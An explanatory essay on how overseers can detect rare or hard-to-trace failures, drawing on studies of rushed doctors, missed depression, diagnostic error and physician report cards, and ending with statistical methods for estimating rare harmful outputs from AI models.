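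Doctors may have recorded fewer diagnoses because they missed problems, noticed them without writing them down, or put them off until another visit. The extra scheduled follow-up suggests that doctors postponed some problems on purpose, which may be sensible. The unscheduled visits are more worrying because they suggest that patients went home with something unresolved. The manager in the clinic example would not see either kind of visit as a bad sign, because the booking system adds every returning patient to the number of patients seen.

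### Prescriptions

Prescriptions are easier to judge from records because some drugs and conditions have clear rules about what a doctor shouldn't prescribe. Neprash, Mulcahy and colleagues (2023), in *Association of Primary Care Visit Length With Potentially Inappropriate Prescribing*, analysed 8.1 million visits to about 8,100 American primary care doctors in 2017. They compared longer and shorter visits to the same doctor, adjusting for each visit's complexity and scheduled length.

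For each additional minute a visit lasted, patients with an infection such as a cold were 0.11 percentage points less likely to be prescribed an inappropriate antibiotic. Patients with a painful condition were 0.01 points less likely to be prescribed a risky combination of an opioid and a benzodiazepine, a type of sedative. Older adults, however, were 0.004 points more likely to be prescribed a drug that guidelines advise against at their age.

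These effects are small. If they added up evenly, five extra minutes would mean about one fewer inappropriate antibiotic in every 180 visits and one fewer risky combination in every 2,000. With millions of visits, even tiny differences are statistically significant, including the one for older adults, for whom the same five minutes would mean one more unsuitable prescription in every 5,000 visits. Perhaps doctors get through more of an older patient's medicines in a longer visit. It is also unclear what causes what, because a doctor who refuses an antibiotic may have to explain why, which makes the visit longer.

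*Physicians under Pressure* (Allen, Gyrd-Hansen and colleagues, 2022), an English study, also looked at antibiotics. Broad-spectrum antibiotics kill many kinds of bacteria, so a doctor can prescribe one without waiting for a laboratory test. Narrow-spectrum drugs contribute less to antibiotic resistance, but they often require a test and some persuasion. A hurried doctor can therefore save time by prescribing a broad-spectrum drug, but the added resistance can harm other people. The study combined surveys in which general practitioners (GPs) rated the pressure they were under with their practices' prescribing records. When a GP reported more pressure, the broad-spectrum share of the practice's antibiotics was on average 0.29 percentage points higher, a relative increase of 6.4% over the typical share of about 4.5%.

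The evidence is weaker than it looks from the headline figure. The survey covered individual doctors, but the prescribing data covered whole practices, and the link was not significant in practices with more than ten GPs. All six measures of pressure showed a link in the same direction. Their average was significant at the usual 5% level, but none of them was significant on its own.

Between 2010 and 2017, the proportion of GPs reporting considerable or high pressure from patients' demands rose from 65% to 84%, while the broad-spectrum share of antibiotic prescriptions fell from 8% to 4%. English regulators discourage broad-spectrum antibiotics and monitor prescribing, so a part of the job that was checked improved while doctors felt increasingly pressed, though the monitoring may not have caused the improvement. An overseer therefore can't assume from better prescribing figures that doctors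 have enough time.

Studies disagree on whether time pressure makes doctors prescribe more or fewer opioids. Freedman and colleagues found fewer opioid prescriptions under time pressure. Neprash and Barnett, whose results Allen and colleagues summarise, found that doctors were 33% more likely to prescribe opioids as the workday went on and 17% more likely when appointments ran late. Time pressure could increase prescribing because an opioid may be a quick way to end a difficult conversation, or reduce it because prescribing one may require checks that a hurried doctor would rather avoid.

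### Advice that costs time

The most useful evidence about which care doctors leave out comes from a Dutch study, *Labour intensity of guidelines may have a greater effect on adherence* (van den Berg, de Bakker and colleagues, 2009). It used records from around 2001 to check 170,677 decisions by 130 GPs, each against one of 41 indicators taken from national guidelines. For example, the guideline advised against antibiotics for an acute sore throat, so prescribing them counted as a departure. Three practising GPs judged whether following each piece of advice would make the visit longer or shorter.

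GPs who handled more patients a week followed the guidelines as often as those who handled fewer, although the researchers had expected busy doctors to follow them less often. After the researchers adjusted for other factors, the most and least compliant GPs were less than ten percentage points apart.

The differences between pieces of advice were much larger. Compared with neutral advice, which didn't change the length of the visit, the odds ratio for following advice was 0.46 if it lengthened the visit and 1.55 if it shortened it. The odds are the chance that a GP follows the advice divided by the chance that the GP doesn't. If GPs follow neutral advice 60% of the time, they would follow advice that lengthens the visit about 41% of the time and advice that shortens it about 70% of the time.

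Busy and less busy GPs also showed the same gap between the two kinds of advice, so leaving out time-consuming care looks like a general habit rather than something only overworked doctors do. An overseer who compares busy doctors with the rest may therefore miss the problem, and lightening the load of the busiest doctors might not change the habit.

Van den Berg and colleagues measured workload crudely, though. They counted a GP's average weekly contacts and didn't know how many hours that GP worked on a given day. The same doctor might well decide differently on a busy day and a quiet one, and the studies of late-running clinics can detect that kind of difference. The finding about time-consuming advice also has a narrower basis than 170,677 decisions might suggest, because it compares only 41 kinds of advice, which differ in more than the time they take. For instance, doctors were far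 more likely to follow advice about referrals than other advice.

Saving time can't be the whole explanation. GPs were more likely to follow advice that made a return visit less likely, but also advice that made one more likely. Van den Berg and colleagues attribute this to medical judgement and concern for patients. GPs who were more satisfied with their available time followed the guidelines slightly less often, perhaps because following them takes time.

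Time pressure can lead a doctor to prescribe an unnecessary drug in one visit and omit a question in the next. In the sore-throat example, writing a prescription is quicker than explaining to a patient who expects antibiotics why they won't help. The Dutch panel found no clear relation between how long advice took and whether it told doctors to do something or to refrain.

Doctors' accounts fit this pattern. In one study that Mason and colleagues review, GPs working outside normal hours described their work as "firefighting". They dealt with the immediate problem, stopped collecting information and made sure the patient had somewhere to turn if things got worse. In the focus groups for *Physicians’ experiences of assessing and supporting fatigued patients in primary care*, doctors said they couldn't assess tired patients thoroughly even in visits of twenty or thirty minutes, with more than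 a month until the next one. Some wrote sick notes they might otherwise have avoided. One described the feeling as "I am not going to get out of this any other way". A sick note ends the visit and may well satisfy the patient, but it doesn't explain the tiredness, which can be a sign of depression.

Doctors tend to skip care that lengthens the visit and that the patient didn't come for, and asking a patient with back pain about mood fits both descriptions. The clinic example is therefore plausible, but it is inferred from findings about sore throats and other recorded problems. The one finding here that bears directly on mental health goes against it. Van den Berg and colleagues cite a Dutch study by Zantinge and colleagues. According to its title, GPs' workload "does not affect their awareness of patients' psychological problems", although GPs who felt short of time were less patient-centred.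 As in the guideline study, comparing doctors by workload would miss anything that busy and less busy doctors overlook equally often.

### Diagnoses that nobody recorded

Experiments that use written cases test how doctors interpret facts that they would have to ask for in a real visit. One case in the Saudi experiment describes a man with severe diarrhoea and mentions that he had recently taken an antibiotic, which is the clue to the diagnosis. A hurried resident could overlook this clue, but doesn't have to ask for it. The doctor in the clinic example never gets the facts, so the experiments could underestimate the harm that haste does in a real visit. They could also overestimate it, because a resident at a screen can't ask the patient to come back next week.

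Studies of clinic records have a different limitation. The Dutch researchers could score a decision only if the GP had recorded the diagnosis the guideline covered. If the doctor wrote down only "back pain", the researchers could at most judge the treatment of her back. Her visit would also pass the American prescribing study's check as long as the painkiller was suitable.

The studies by Neprash and by Freedman and colleagues come closest, because they count the diagnoses that doctors record and show that the number falls when time is short. But these counts can't show which patients had an illness that the doctor left out. If a patient has back pain and a second illness that the doctor doesn't record, her record lists one diagnosis, as does the record of a patient who has only back pain. Only a separate assessment of both patients would tell them apart.

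## How do researchers find the illnesses that doctors miss?

Researchers can find illnesses that doctors never recorded by assessing patients independently, sending in actors with scripted illnesses, searching records for signs that something went wrong, or identifying patients who were at high risk and checking what happened to them. For depression, only independent assessments and actors reveal much. The other two methods suit illnesses such as cancer and heart attacks, which sooner or later lead to a scan, an emergency or a death.

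### Assessing every patient

The most direct method is to assess every patient in the same thorough way, whatever the doctor concluded, and compare the results with the doctor's diagnoses. This assessment, called the *reference standard*, is the best available independent way to establish whether a patient has the illness. For depression, it is ideally an interview with set questions about each symptom.

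*Clinical diagnosis of depression in primary care* (Mitchell, Vaze and Rao, 2009) pooled 41 studies, covering 50,371 patients, that checked GPs' unaided judgement against such interviews. The GPs identified depression in 47.3% of the patients who had it but recorded it in the notes of only 33.6%. Counting missed cases from the notes alone would therefore have included some patients whose doctor had noticed the depression but not written it down.

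GPs also diagnosed depression in patients who did not have it. In the 19 studies that measured both kinds of error, they recognised about half of the depressed patients and correctly ruled out depression in 81% of the others. Suppose 22 of every 100 patients are depressed, roughly the rate Mitchell and colleagues used. A GP with this accuracy finds 11 of them, misses 11, and wrongly diagnoses depression in about 15 of the remaining 78. More than half of the GP's diagnoses of depression are wrong. Urging GPs to diagnose depression more readily would reduce missed cases but add to these mistakes.

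Interviews are expensive, so many researchers use questionnaires instead. Kvalbein-Olsen, Aakhus and colleagues (2023), in *Unrecognised depression among older people*, asked Norwegian patients aged 65 or over to complete a nine-question form on depressive symptoms. Their GPs separately recorded what each patient had talked about and whether they knew of or suspected depression. Of the 38 patients with moderate symptoms, only 12 had mentioned a psychological problem during the visit. The GPs already knew about the depression in 22 of the 38 and suspected it in another four, but did not recognise it in the other 12 (31.6%). They often knew about depression that the patient hadn't brought up that day, probably in part because two-thirds of these patients came at least five times a year. Because there were only 38 patients, the true share of unrecognised cases could be anywhere from about 19%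 to 47%. The GPs had also volunteered for a study of depression and had to fill in a form asking about it, which may have made them more alert than usual.

The best evidence on patients like the one with back pain comes from a Spanish study, *Systematic depression screening in high-risk patients attending primary care* (Romera, Montejo and colleagues, 2013), in which 69 doctors assessed every tenth patient with a questionnaire and, if the score was high, an interview. The doctors identified 525 patients with major depression. Among those who had come about physical symptoms, the odds of already having a depression diagnosis on record were 0.58 times those of the other patients. For example, if doctors recognised depression in 60% of the others, they would recognise it in about 47% of those with physical symptoms. Most of the 525 had seen their doctor before, with an average of 3.4 visits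 in the previous three months, so the doctors had usually had several chances to ask. However, the diagnosis may partly explain the reason for the visit, because patients already diagnosed with depression are more likely to come back to talk about their mood.

Hospital specialists may do worse than GPs. Fallowfield, Ratcliffe and colleagues (2001), in *Psychiatric morbidity and its recognition by doctors in patients with cancer*, gave 2,297 British cancer patients a short questionnaire about distress before they saw one of 143 doctors. The doctors then rated each patient's distress without seeing the answers. They recognised distress in only 29% of the patients with high scores, even though they knew about the assessment and were being filmed.

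Doctors spent an average of 17.7 minutes with the distressed patients they recognised and 14.9 minutes with those they missed. Longer visits may help doctors notice distress, or talking about distress may make visits longer. Most of the research has the same problem. Hutton and Gunn (2007), in *Do longer consultations improve the management of psychological problems in general practice?*, reviewed 29 papers and found that visits with a recorded psychological diagnosis were longer. They also found some evidence that diagnoses were more accurate in longer visits, but no relevant randomised trial. In one British comparison from 1983, a practice whose visits averaged about five minutes recorded psychological problems almost as often as one whose visits averaged eight (7.1% and 7.5%). The comparison covered only two practices, and neither figure shows how many patients actually had such problems.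 This evidence doesn't show how much more depression a clinic would find by adding five minutes to every visit.

Published recognition rates vary widely, partly because researchers count different things. In *Depression symptomatology and diagnosis*, a study of two large urban American clinics, doctors had diagnosed depression in 31% of the 229 patients whose questionnaires showed significant symptoms. This rate isn't directly comparable with the much higher Norwegian one, which counted a GP's suspicion as recognition.

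| Patients | How researchers identified the problem | What counted as recognition | Share recognised |
|---|---|---|---|
| GP patients in 41 studies (Mitchell and colleagues) | Interview | GP identified depression | 47% |
| The same review | Interview | Depression in the notes | 34% |
| Spanish patients receiving usual care (Romera and colleagues) | Questionnaire, then interview | Diagnosis in the record | 48% |
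| Older Norwegians with moderate symptoms (Kvalbein-Olsen and colleagues) | Questionnaire | GP knew of or suspected depression | 68% |
| American clinic patients (*Depression symptomatology and diagnosis*) | Questionnaire | Doctor's diagnosis | 31% |
| British cancer patients (Fallowfield and colleagues) | Questionnaire on distress | Doctor's rating after the visit | 29% |

### Actors who pose as patients

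Real patients differ in how ill they are and how much they tell the doctor. To remove these differences, researchers train actors, called unannounced standardised patients, to present the same symptoms and history to many doctors. The doctors have usually agreed to such visits but don't know when they will happen. Each visit is a *planted case*, meaning that the researchers know the right answer and the doctor doesn't. Overseers can use the same technique.

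For *Influence of patients' requests for direct-to-consumer advertised antidepressants* (2005), Kravitz, Epstein and colleagues sent actors on 298 visits to 152 American primary care doctors. Some actors played a patient with major depression and others a patient with adjustment disorder, a milder reaction to pain or to an event such as a divorce. According to NEJM Clinician, the patients they played also had low back pain or wrist pain, like the patient in the clinic example. The researchers randomly chose whether the actor would ask for an advertised antidepressant by name, ask for medicine in general, or ask for nothing.

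When actors portraying major depression asked for nothing, 56% received what the researchers considered minimally acceptable care, meaning an antidepressant, a referral or a follow-up appointment within two weeks. When they asked for medicine without naming a drug, 98% did. Doctors also considered and recorded depression more often when the actors made a request (88% of visits) than when they did not (65%), according to the US National Institute of Mental Health's *Actor patients' requests for medications boost prescribing for depression*. The actors portrayed the same illness in every visit, so this is strong evidence that a depressed patient's care depends on what the patient brings up.

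Requests also led to prescriptions that were harder to justify. Among actors portraying adjustment disorder, 55% of those who asked for a drug by brand name received an antidepressant, compared with 10% of those who asked for nothing.

Actors can carry hidden recorders, so researchers can also compare doctors' notes with recordings of the visits. For *Impact of Unannounced Standardized Patient Audit and Feedback*, Schwartz, Peskin and colleagues (2020) sent actors to 59 doctors and nurse practitioners in New Jersey. In the first round of visits, the clinicians identified depression 52% of the time. The researchers also checked whether tasks had been done and recorded, and in about 18% of these checks, the task was in the notes but not on the recording. A clinic manager who counts completed records would give full credit for those tasks.

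Notes can also leave out things that were said. The Regenstrief Institute (2024) reports that when researchers recorded real appointments, 92% of the notes mentioned psychosocial issues the clinician raised, but only 45% mentioned those the patient raised.

A doctor's mistake may not show in the notes, even when they are accurate and complete. Weiner, Schwartz and Weaver (2010), in *Contextual errors and failures in individualizing patient care*, used actors to study how doctors deal with a patient's circumstances. One actor played a man whose asthma was getting worse because he couldn't afford his inhaler. A doctor who doesn't ask about money may prescribe a stronger drug, which he can't afford either. Doctors gave error-free care in 73% of the simple visits, 22% of those where the patient's circumstances mattered, and 9% of those where there was also a medical complication.

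The stronger asthma drug looks reasonable to anyone reading the notes, because worsening asthma often calls for one. Schwartz, Weiner and colleagues estimated in *Uncharted territory* that errors in 399 of these visits would have cost about $174,000 in missed or unnecessary care. A reviewer with only the medical records could have detected $8,745 of that, or 5%. Two of the researchers own a company that sells this kind of assessment to clinics, so they had an interest in showing that records miss a lot. The percentage also depends on the four cases they chose to script, but the reason for the gap would apply to other cases too.

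Actors can also help to distinguish doctors who don't know what to do from those who don't make the effort. Das, Holla and colleagues (2016), in *Quality and Accountability in Health Care Delivery*, used them in rural India, where most private providers had no medical qualifications. Private providers still completed more of the recommended questions and examinations than public providers did, and recommended the correct treatment equally often. Doctors who worked in both a public and a private clinic did better in the private one on every measure of quality. The same doctor presumably knows as much in both places, so much of the difference must come from effort or working conditions. In private care, though, higher prices went with more unnecessary treatment as well as more correct treatment.

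Using actors has limits too. They can describe chest pain but can't produce a blocked artery on a scan. They are nearly always new patients, so their doctors can't draw on years of knowing them, as the Norwegian GPs could. Doctors who agree to take part may also be better than those who refuse, and only 53% to 61% of the doctors approached for the antidepressant study agreed. Because researchers choose the cases, the results measure how often doctors miss a particular scripted illness, not how many real patients leave with an unrecognised illness.

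### Searching the records

Reviewers can search patients' records for clues to a missed diagnosis, such as an abnormal scan that nobody followed up or an emergency admission soon after a routine visit. Singh, Meyer and Thomas (2014) combined three such studies in *The frequency of diagnostic errors in outpatient care* and estimated that about 5% of American adults, or 12 million people, experience a diagnostic error in outpatient care each year. This method can find a lung cancer that was visible on an earlier X-ray, but not an illness that left no clue in the record.

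Estimates of the total harm are less certain. Marang-van de Mheen, Thomas and Graber (2023) recall an early "back-of-the-napkin" figure of 40,000 to 80,000 deaths a year in American hospitals. *Burden of Serious Harms from Diagnostic Error in the USA* (Newman-Toker et al., 2023) estimates that about 795,000 Americans a year die or become permanently disabled because of a misdiagnosis. The two figures aren't directly comparable, since the newer one includes disability and care outside hospitals.

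The figure of 795,000 people is an estimate, not a count. The researchers started with the number of new cases of dangerous diseases, mainly infections, cancers and vascular diseases such as stroke. They multiplied it by the share of cases that doctors misdiagnose and the share of misdiagnosed patients who suffer serious harm as a result, both taken largely from earlier studies, and then scaled up to all diseases. Errors in these inputs multiply. Suppose a disease has a million new cases a year, doctors miss 10% of them, and 40% of the missed patients suffer serious harm, for a total of 40,000 people. If both percentages are actually half as large, the total is 10,000. Newman-Toker and colleagues reran the calculation many times with varying inputs and got a plausible range of roughly 600,000 to a million. But if the earlier studies took place in unusually bad hospitals, for example, the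 whole range would be too high.

Graber (2013), in *The incidence of diagnostic error in medicine*, had already concluded that no available method was well suited to measuring how often diagnostic errors occur. The methods included autopsies, case reviews, surveys, voluntary reports, closed malpractice claims and actors posing as patients. Researchers also disagree about what counts as an error. As AHRQ's *Defining Diagnostic Errors and Diagnostic Performance* points out, the best decision is sometimes to wait and see how the symptoms develop. A reviewer who knows the patient turned out to have cancer may call that wait an error, even if it was sensible at the time. So these national totals are good evidence that misdiagnosis does a lot of serious harm, but weak evidence of exactly how much.

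### Following patients nobody tested

If a doctor never orders a test, there is no result to show whether the patient needed it. In *Diagnosing Physician Error*, Mullainathan and Obermeyer (2019) addressed this problem for heart attacks using records of 246,265 emergency visits to a leading American hospital. Doctors tested for a blocked heart artery in 2.9% of visits. The researchers trained a computer model on part of the data to predict which patients would turn out to have a blockage, using only information available when the patient arrived. They then applied the model to patients whose data had not been used to train it.

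The model rated many untested patients as high-risk, but doctors may have had good reasons not to test them. A doctor can see that a patient looks well, or read an electrocardiogram (ECG, a recording of the heart's electrical activity), and the model had access to neither. If its predictions were right, testing the high-risk untested patients would have found ten times as many blockages as doctors had found, which Mullainathan and Obermeyer considered implausible. When they added ECG data where it was available, the predicted risk fell for 97.5% of patients. Simply comparing the doctors' decisions with the model's predictions would therefore have greatly exaggerated the number of missed cases.

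So they looked at what happened to the untested patients over the next 30 days. Doctors' own guidelines suggest considering a test when the risk of a serious heart problem or death in that period is above 2%. The rate was 1.1% among all untested patients, but 15.6% in the group that the model rated most at risk. That group included only about a hundred visits. Combining it with the next group gives firmer evidence, a rate of 8.3% among several hundred visits.

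Among high-risk patients who had neither an ECG nor further testing, 4.3% had a serious heart problem or died within 30 days. In many of these cases, doctors seem not to have suspected a heart problem. If they had, they would have ordered an ECG, which is cheap and harmless, even for a patient they considered too frail for treatment.

Mullainathan and Obermeyer also compared emergency room shifts, because doctors order more tests on some shifts than on others and patients don't choose their shift. On average, arriving during a high-testing shift made no detectable difference to patients' health. But the highest-risk patients were about a third less likely to die within a year if they arrived during the shifts with the most testing rather than the least, a difference of roughly 2.5 percentage points.

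That effect looks too large to come from testing alone. By one of Mullainathan and Obermeyer's measures, the highest-testing shifts tested only about three more of every hundred high-risk patients than the lowest-testing shifts, so nearly every extra test would have had to save a life. Another of their measures shows bigger differences between shifts, but staff who order more tests may also be more careful in other ways. They respond that more careful staff should help lower-risk patients too, and they found no sign of that. The direction of the effect is more convincing than its size. Their estimates of how many tests were missed also range from 16% to almost 100% of the number doctors carried out.

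Doctors also ordered many tests that did little good. Testing cost about $90,000 on average for each year of life it saved, which many health systems would accept, but 62% of the tests cost more than $150,000 per year of life. An overseer who saw only the average would miss both the wasted tests and the patients who needed a test but didn't get one. Ordering fewer tests overall wouldn't solve this, because shifts that tested less also tested fewer high-risk patients. A second analysis, of 4.4 million visits by Medicare patients, also found both overtesting and undertesting, though it had no ECG data and didn't compare shifts.

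This method works because a missed heart attack often leads to an emergency or a death within weeks. It can show that a group of patients needed more attention, but it can't identify which individual patients doctors misjudged.

### Does it help to find more depression?

Some missed depression may matter less than one would expect from the recognition rates. All five Norwegian patients with severe symptoms had GPs who knew they were depressed. Fallowfield and colleagues admit that some of the distress their questionnaire picked up may have been temporary and that an interview might not have found a psychiatric illness. In the review by Mitchell and colleagues, GPs were more accurate when researchers assessed them over three to twelve months rather than at a single visit. A GP who misses depression at one visit may recognise it at a later one, or the patient may have recovered by then.

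But unrecognised depression isn't always mild or brief. Doctors had diagnosed only 38% of the 175 American clinic patients who had both significant symptoms and trouble functioning in daily life. The Spanish patients' current episodes had lasted an average of 408 days, though a few very long episodes probably raise that average.

It is less clear that patients get better when doctors find more cases. *Effectiveness of a tailored implementation programme to improve recognition, diagnosis and treatment* (Sinnema, Majo and colleagues, 2015) describes a Dutch trial in which GPs received a day's training and later some feedback on their work. A randomly chosen half of the practices also received individual support. GPs in those practices recognised 42% of patients who had screened positive for anxiety or depression, compared with 31% in the other practices, though even a note about poor sleep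 counted as recognition. Patients in the supported practices had more follow-up visits and were happier with the information they received, but there was no significant increase in antidepressants or referrals. The paper also describes two earlier programmes. In one, GPs diagnosed and treated more depression with no detectable effect on patients' health, while in the other, patients' symptoms improved.

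The Spanish study tested screening itself. About half of the doctors received a day's training and were told to ask high-risk patients, including those with chronic pain, two questions about low mood and loss of interest. Six months later, these doctors had recognised 58.0% of their depressed patients, compared with 48.1% in the other group. The difference could easily be due to chance, and patients in the two groups were equally ill. Some of the researchers worked for Lilly, which sells antidepressants, so they are unlikely to have played down a benefit. However, the trained doctors screened only "occasionally" on average, though most called the screening feasible. The trial is therefore better evidence about the effect of telling busy doctors to screen than about the effect of screening every time.

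Asking the questions is also only the first step. The questionnaire in the Spanish study correctly classifies about 80% of people with depression and 80% of those without it. If 14 of every 100 patients are depressed, it will flag 11 of them along with 17 who aren't. The clinic must then interview all 28 to find the 11, which would take seven hours if each interview lasts fifteen minutes.

Expert bodies have weighed these drawbacks differently. The US Preventive Services Task Force, which advises on preventive care, recommended screening all adults for depression in 2016 and again in 2023. Its Canadian counterpart recommended against routine screening in 2013. According to the National Elf Service's *Whooley questions have high sensitivity and modest specificity*, Britain's NICE, which writes clinical guidelines, didn't advocate screening everyone in 2009 but did recommend asking two questions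 of people at higher risk, such as those with a long-term physical illness. All three bodies accept that doctors miss much depression. The Canadian panel wanted trials showing that screened patients end up healthier than similar unscreened patients, while the American one was satisfied that screening helps when good diagnosis and treatment follow.

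## When is a harm too rare or too hard to trace to show in the figures?

Researchers can find missed illnesses by looking for them. Most overseers lack the resources to do this, so they wait for serious failures to turn up in complaints, emergency admissions or death rates. A failure may not turn up because it seldom happens, as with overlooked pressure on the spinal nerves, which is fairly easy to trace to a visit. Common failures such as missed depression may not turn up either, because nobody connects the harm with the decision that caused it. Some failures, such as a missed early cancer, are both rare and hard to trace, so only some of an already small number of cases show in the figures.

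### What a clean record proves

Suppose testers put 3,000 questions to a medical chatbot and it answers all of them safely. If it fails at a rate p, and one failure doesn't make another more likely, the chance of n safe answers in a row is (1 − p)ⁿ. To find the highest failure rate that is still reasonably compatible with a clean record, statisticians usually set this chance to 5% and solve for p. The natural logarithm of 0.05 is about −3, and for small p the logarithm of 1 − p is about −p. So n × p is about 3, which gives

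p ≈ 3/n.

Under the *rule of three*, the 95% upper limit on the failure rate after n trials without a failure is about 3/n. A chatbot that answers safely in all 3,000 trials could therefore still have a failure rate of 0.1%. If people use it ten million times a day, that could mean 10,000 failures a day.

In *Probability of adverse events that have not yet occurred*, Eypasch, Lefering and colleagues (1995) recommended the rule to surgeons, who may read reports of operations with no complications or may not yet have had a disaster themselves. A surgeon who has done an operation 100 times without a disaster can rule out only disaster rates above about 3%.

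*The Role of Informative Priors in Zero Numerator Problems* argues that people should combine the clean record with whatever else they know, because using an upper limit as a cautious estimate can backfire in later calculations. Suppose the chatbot's earlier versions failed about once in 100,000 uses, and its developer gives that experience as much weight as 100,000 tests. After 3,000 more safe answers, the best estimate is about one failure in 103,000 uses, or 97 a day, compared with the upper limit of 10,000. But the new tests have hardly changed the estimate, which rests almost entirely on the assumption that the new version behaves like the old ones, and that is what the testers wanted to check.

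### Comparing two doctors

Now take two doctors, one of whom misses a serious illness in 2% of consultations and the other in 3%. To tell them apart, a manager needs n consultations from each, where

n = (1.96 + 0.84)² × [p₁(1 − p₁) + p₂(1 − p₂)] / (p₁ − p₂)².

Here p₁ and p₂ are the two rates. The 1.96 keeps the risk of wrongly finding a difference between two equally good doctors to 5%, and the 0.84 gives the manager an 80% chance of detecting a real difference of this size. The part in square brackets measures how much the two records vary by chance. If the manager learns of every miss, n is about 3,800, which is about eight months' work for a doctor with 5,500 consultations a year.

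If people trace only one miss in twenty to the doctor, the rates in the manager's figures fall to 0.1% and 0.15%. The manager now needs about 78,000 consultations from each doctor, or about 14 years of work. By then the worse doctor will have missed a serious illness in about 780 more patients than the better one. The number of consultations needed rises because the part in square brackets shrinks by a factor of about 20, while the squared gap between the doctors' rates shrinks by a factor of 400.

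If the doctors miss serious illness a tenth as often, the manager needs about ten times as many consultations for the misses to show in the figures, whatever share of them is discovered.

| True rates of missed illness | Share of misses traced | Consultations needed per doctor | Years of work |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2% and 3% | All | 3,800 | 0.7 |
| 2% and 3% | One in twenty | 78,000 | 14 |
| 0.2% and 0.3% | All | 39,000 | 7 |
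| 0.2% and 0.3% | One in twenty | 784,000 | 143 |

These are best-case numbers, since they hold only if both doctors see similar patients and nobody blames a doctor for a harm with some other cause. If each doctor in the 14-year example also gets the blame for unrelated harms in 1% of consultations, the recorded rates become 1.1% and 1.15%, and the manager needs about 700,000 consultations from each. And if a miss takes five years to come to light, the 14-year comparison takes 19 years.

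A clean record is also weaker evidence when testers miss failures. If the chatbot's testers recognise only one unsafe answer in twenty, their 3,000 clean tests rule out only failure rates above 2%, so the chatbot could still be giving as many as 200,000 unsafe answers a day.

### Report cards for individual doctors

Health insurers and clinics have long tried to compare doctors by their patients' results. *The Unreliability of Individual Physician “Report Cards”* (Hofer, Hayward and colleagues, 1999) examined such comparisons for diabetes, using data on 3,642 patients of 232 American doctors at three sites. The researchers measured how often patients visited a clinic or went into hospital and, at one site, a large health maintenance organisation (an insurer that runs its own clinics), also laboratory costs and blood sugar control. None of these is especially rare or hard to count, so the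 study mainly tests whether an overseer can trace patients' results to their doctor.

After allowing for chance and for differences in patients' health, age and income, Hofer and colleagues could attribute to the doctor at most 4% of the variation in clinic visits and about 1% of the variation in hospital stays. The rest came from chance or from unmeasured differences between patients. With a simpler analysis of the kind insurers commonly used, the figures would have been 13% and 8%.

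A small effect can still show up if a doctor has enough patients. If c is the share of the variation due to the doctor and n is the number of patients, then

reliability = n × c / (1 + (n − 1) × c).

Reliability is the share of the differences between doctors' scores that reflects real differences in their practice, and people often treat 0.80 as the minimum for decisions about individuals. With c at 4% and 16 patients, the average in the study, reliability is 0.40. A doctor would need about 100 patients with diabetes to reach 0.80, or about 400 if c is 1%. At the health maintenance organisation, the typical doctor had 29, and none of the more than 250 doctors had over 85. Most other long-term illnesses are less common than diabetes, so doctors would have even fewer patients with them.

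Doctors could also improve their scores by dropping a few patients, without giving better care. Hofer and colleagues took the tenth of doctors whose patients had the worst blood sugar results in 1991 and calculated what would happen if each dropped the one to three patients with the highest levels. Most of these doctors would have had much better scores in 1992, even after detailed adjustment for how ill their patients were. About half of the improvement would have come from dropping the patients, and the rest would have happened anyway because extreme results tend to move back towards the average.

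The study doesn't show that all the doctors were equally good. It covered one illness at three sites in the early 1990s and didn't look at specific tasks, such as eye and foot examinations, where doctors may differ more. Hofer and colleagues cite work by Orav and colleagues in which the practitioner accounted for up to 24% of the variation in how well patients on the heart drug digoxin were managed. But a doctor's score on one guideline hardly predicted their score on another, so an overseer couldn't judge a doctor's overall care from a few narrow scores.

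Pooling the patients of many doctors gives a larger sample. *Using Consistently Low Performance to Identify Low-Quality Physician Groups* covers 890 American physician groups between 2016 and 2019. Among patients with diabetes, differences between groups still accounted for little of the variation, from under 1% for hospital use to about 5% for whether patients had a blood sugar test. But because each group had so many patients, the testing measures were highly reliable, while the measure of hospital use was moderately reliable. A payer can therefore tell quite accurately which groups order the test, but less accurately which ones keep their patients out of hospital.

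Large numbers don't show who or what caused a result, either. *What is the empirical evidence that hospitals with higher-risk adjusted mortality rates provide poorer quality care?* reviewed 36 studies and found that studies using the same approach reached conflicting conclusions. One found fewer deaths in hospitals that followed recommended care more closely, and another did not.

Overseers often respond by judging the steps of care rather than the results. *Composite measures of quality of health care* recommends this especially for results that take years to appear, such as a cancer's return. *Performance management of generalist care for hospitalised multimorbid patients*, a review of how to judge hospital doctors whose patients have several illnesses, adds that results depend on the whole team, the hospital and the patient, while steps are easier to attribute to one doctor. Judging steps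 is reasonable, but it covers only those that somebody thought to list and can look up. A doctor who never asks about mood would still score well on a list of recommended steps for back pain.

### Forecasting rare failures in AI systems

AI developers can run far more tests than a clinic manager can, but plain testing is still expensive when failures are rare. Kim, Gu and colleagues (2026), in *Measuring Five-Nines Reliability*, calculate that it takes around ten million answers to measure a failure rate of 1 in 100,000 to within about a tenth of its value. Since 2025, researchers have found several ways to measure rare failures with fewer answers.

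Jones, Tong and colleagues (2025), in *Forecasting Rare Language Model Behaviors*, extrapolate from test questions that came close to producing a harmful answer. A language model's answers vary, so a question it answers safely in a test still has some chance of producing a harmful answer next time. Jones and colleagues estimated this chance for each question and found that the highest chance in the set grows in a regular way as the number of questions increases. If that chance is written as 10⁻ᵏ, k shrinks by roughly the same proportion with every tenfold increase in questions.

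For example, suppose the riskiest of 100 questions has a 1 in 10,000 chance of a harmful answer (k = 4) and the riskiest of 1,000 has a 1 in 1,000 chance (k = 3). Each tenfold increase in the number of questions multiplies k by three quarters. The forecast for the riskiest of 10,000 questions is then k = 2.25, or a chance of about 1 in 180, and for the riskiest of 100,000 it is about 1 in 50. In practice, Jones and colleagues fitted the trend to the ten riskiest questions in the test set.

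The researchers tested this method on models from Anthropic, the AI company where most of them work, using questions designed to obtain dangerous chemical or biological information. From tests of 100 to 1,000 questions, they forecast the highest risk among 10,000 to 90,000 questions. The forecasts were within a factor of ten of the true value 72% of the time and too low 34% of the time. A simpler method, which fitted a curve to all the questions, was too low 72% of the time. The researchers' forecasts could still be far off, with an average error of a factor of about 50.

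A developer could use such a forecast to decide whether a product needs more work, but could hardly use it to promise a particular failure rate. The forecast also depends on people asking the same kinds of questions after release as in the tests, although attackers adapt and ordinary users find new uses. And because repeated sampling takes a lot of computation, most of the experiments measured the chance of one particular harmful sentence or keyword, which is only a proxy for useful instructions.

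Testers can also ask more of the questions most likely to cause failures and then adjust the results to match normal use, a technique called importance sampling. If one question in 1,000 is risky in normal use but half of the test questions are, risky questions are 500 times as common in the test, so each failure on one counts as 1/500 of a failure. Kim and colleagues applied this to school mathematics problems with changeable names and numbers. Their program used early failures to choose which values to try more often, and in the best case it needed 1/156 as many answers as plain sampling. The problems had known answers and the three models were small, so checking took little effort.

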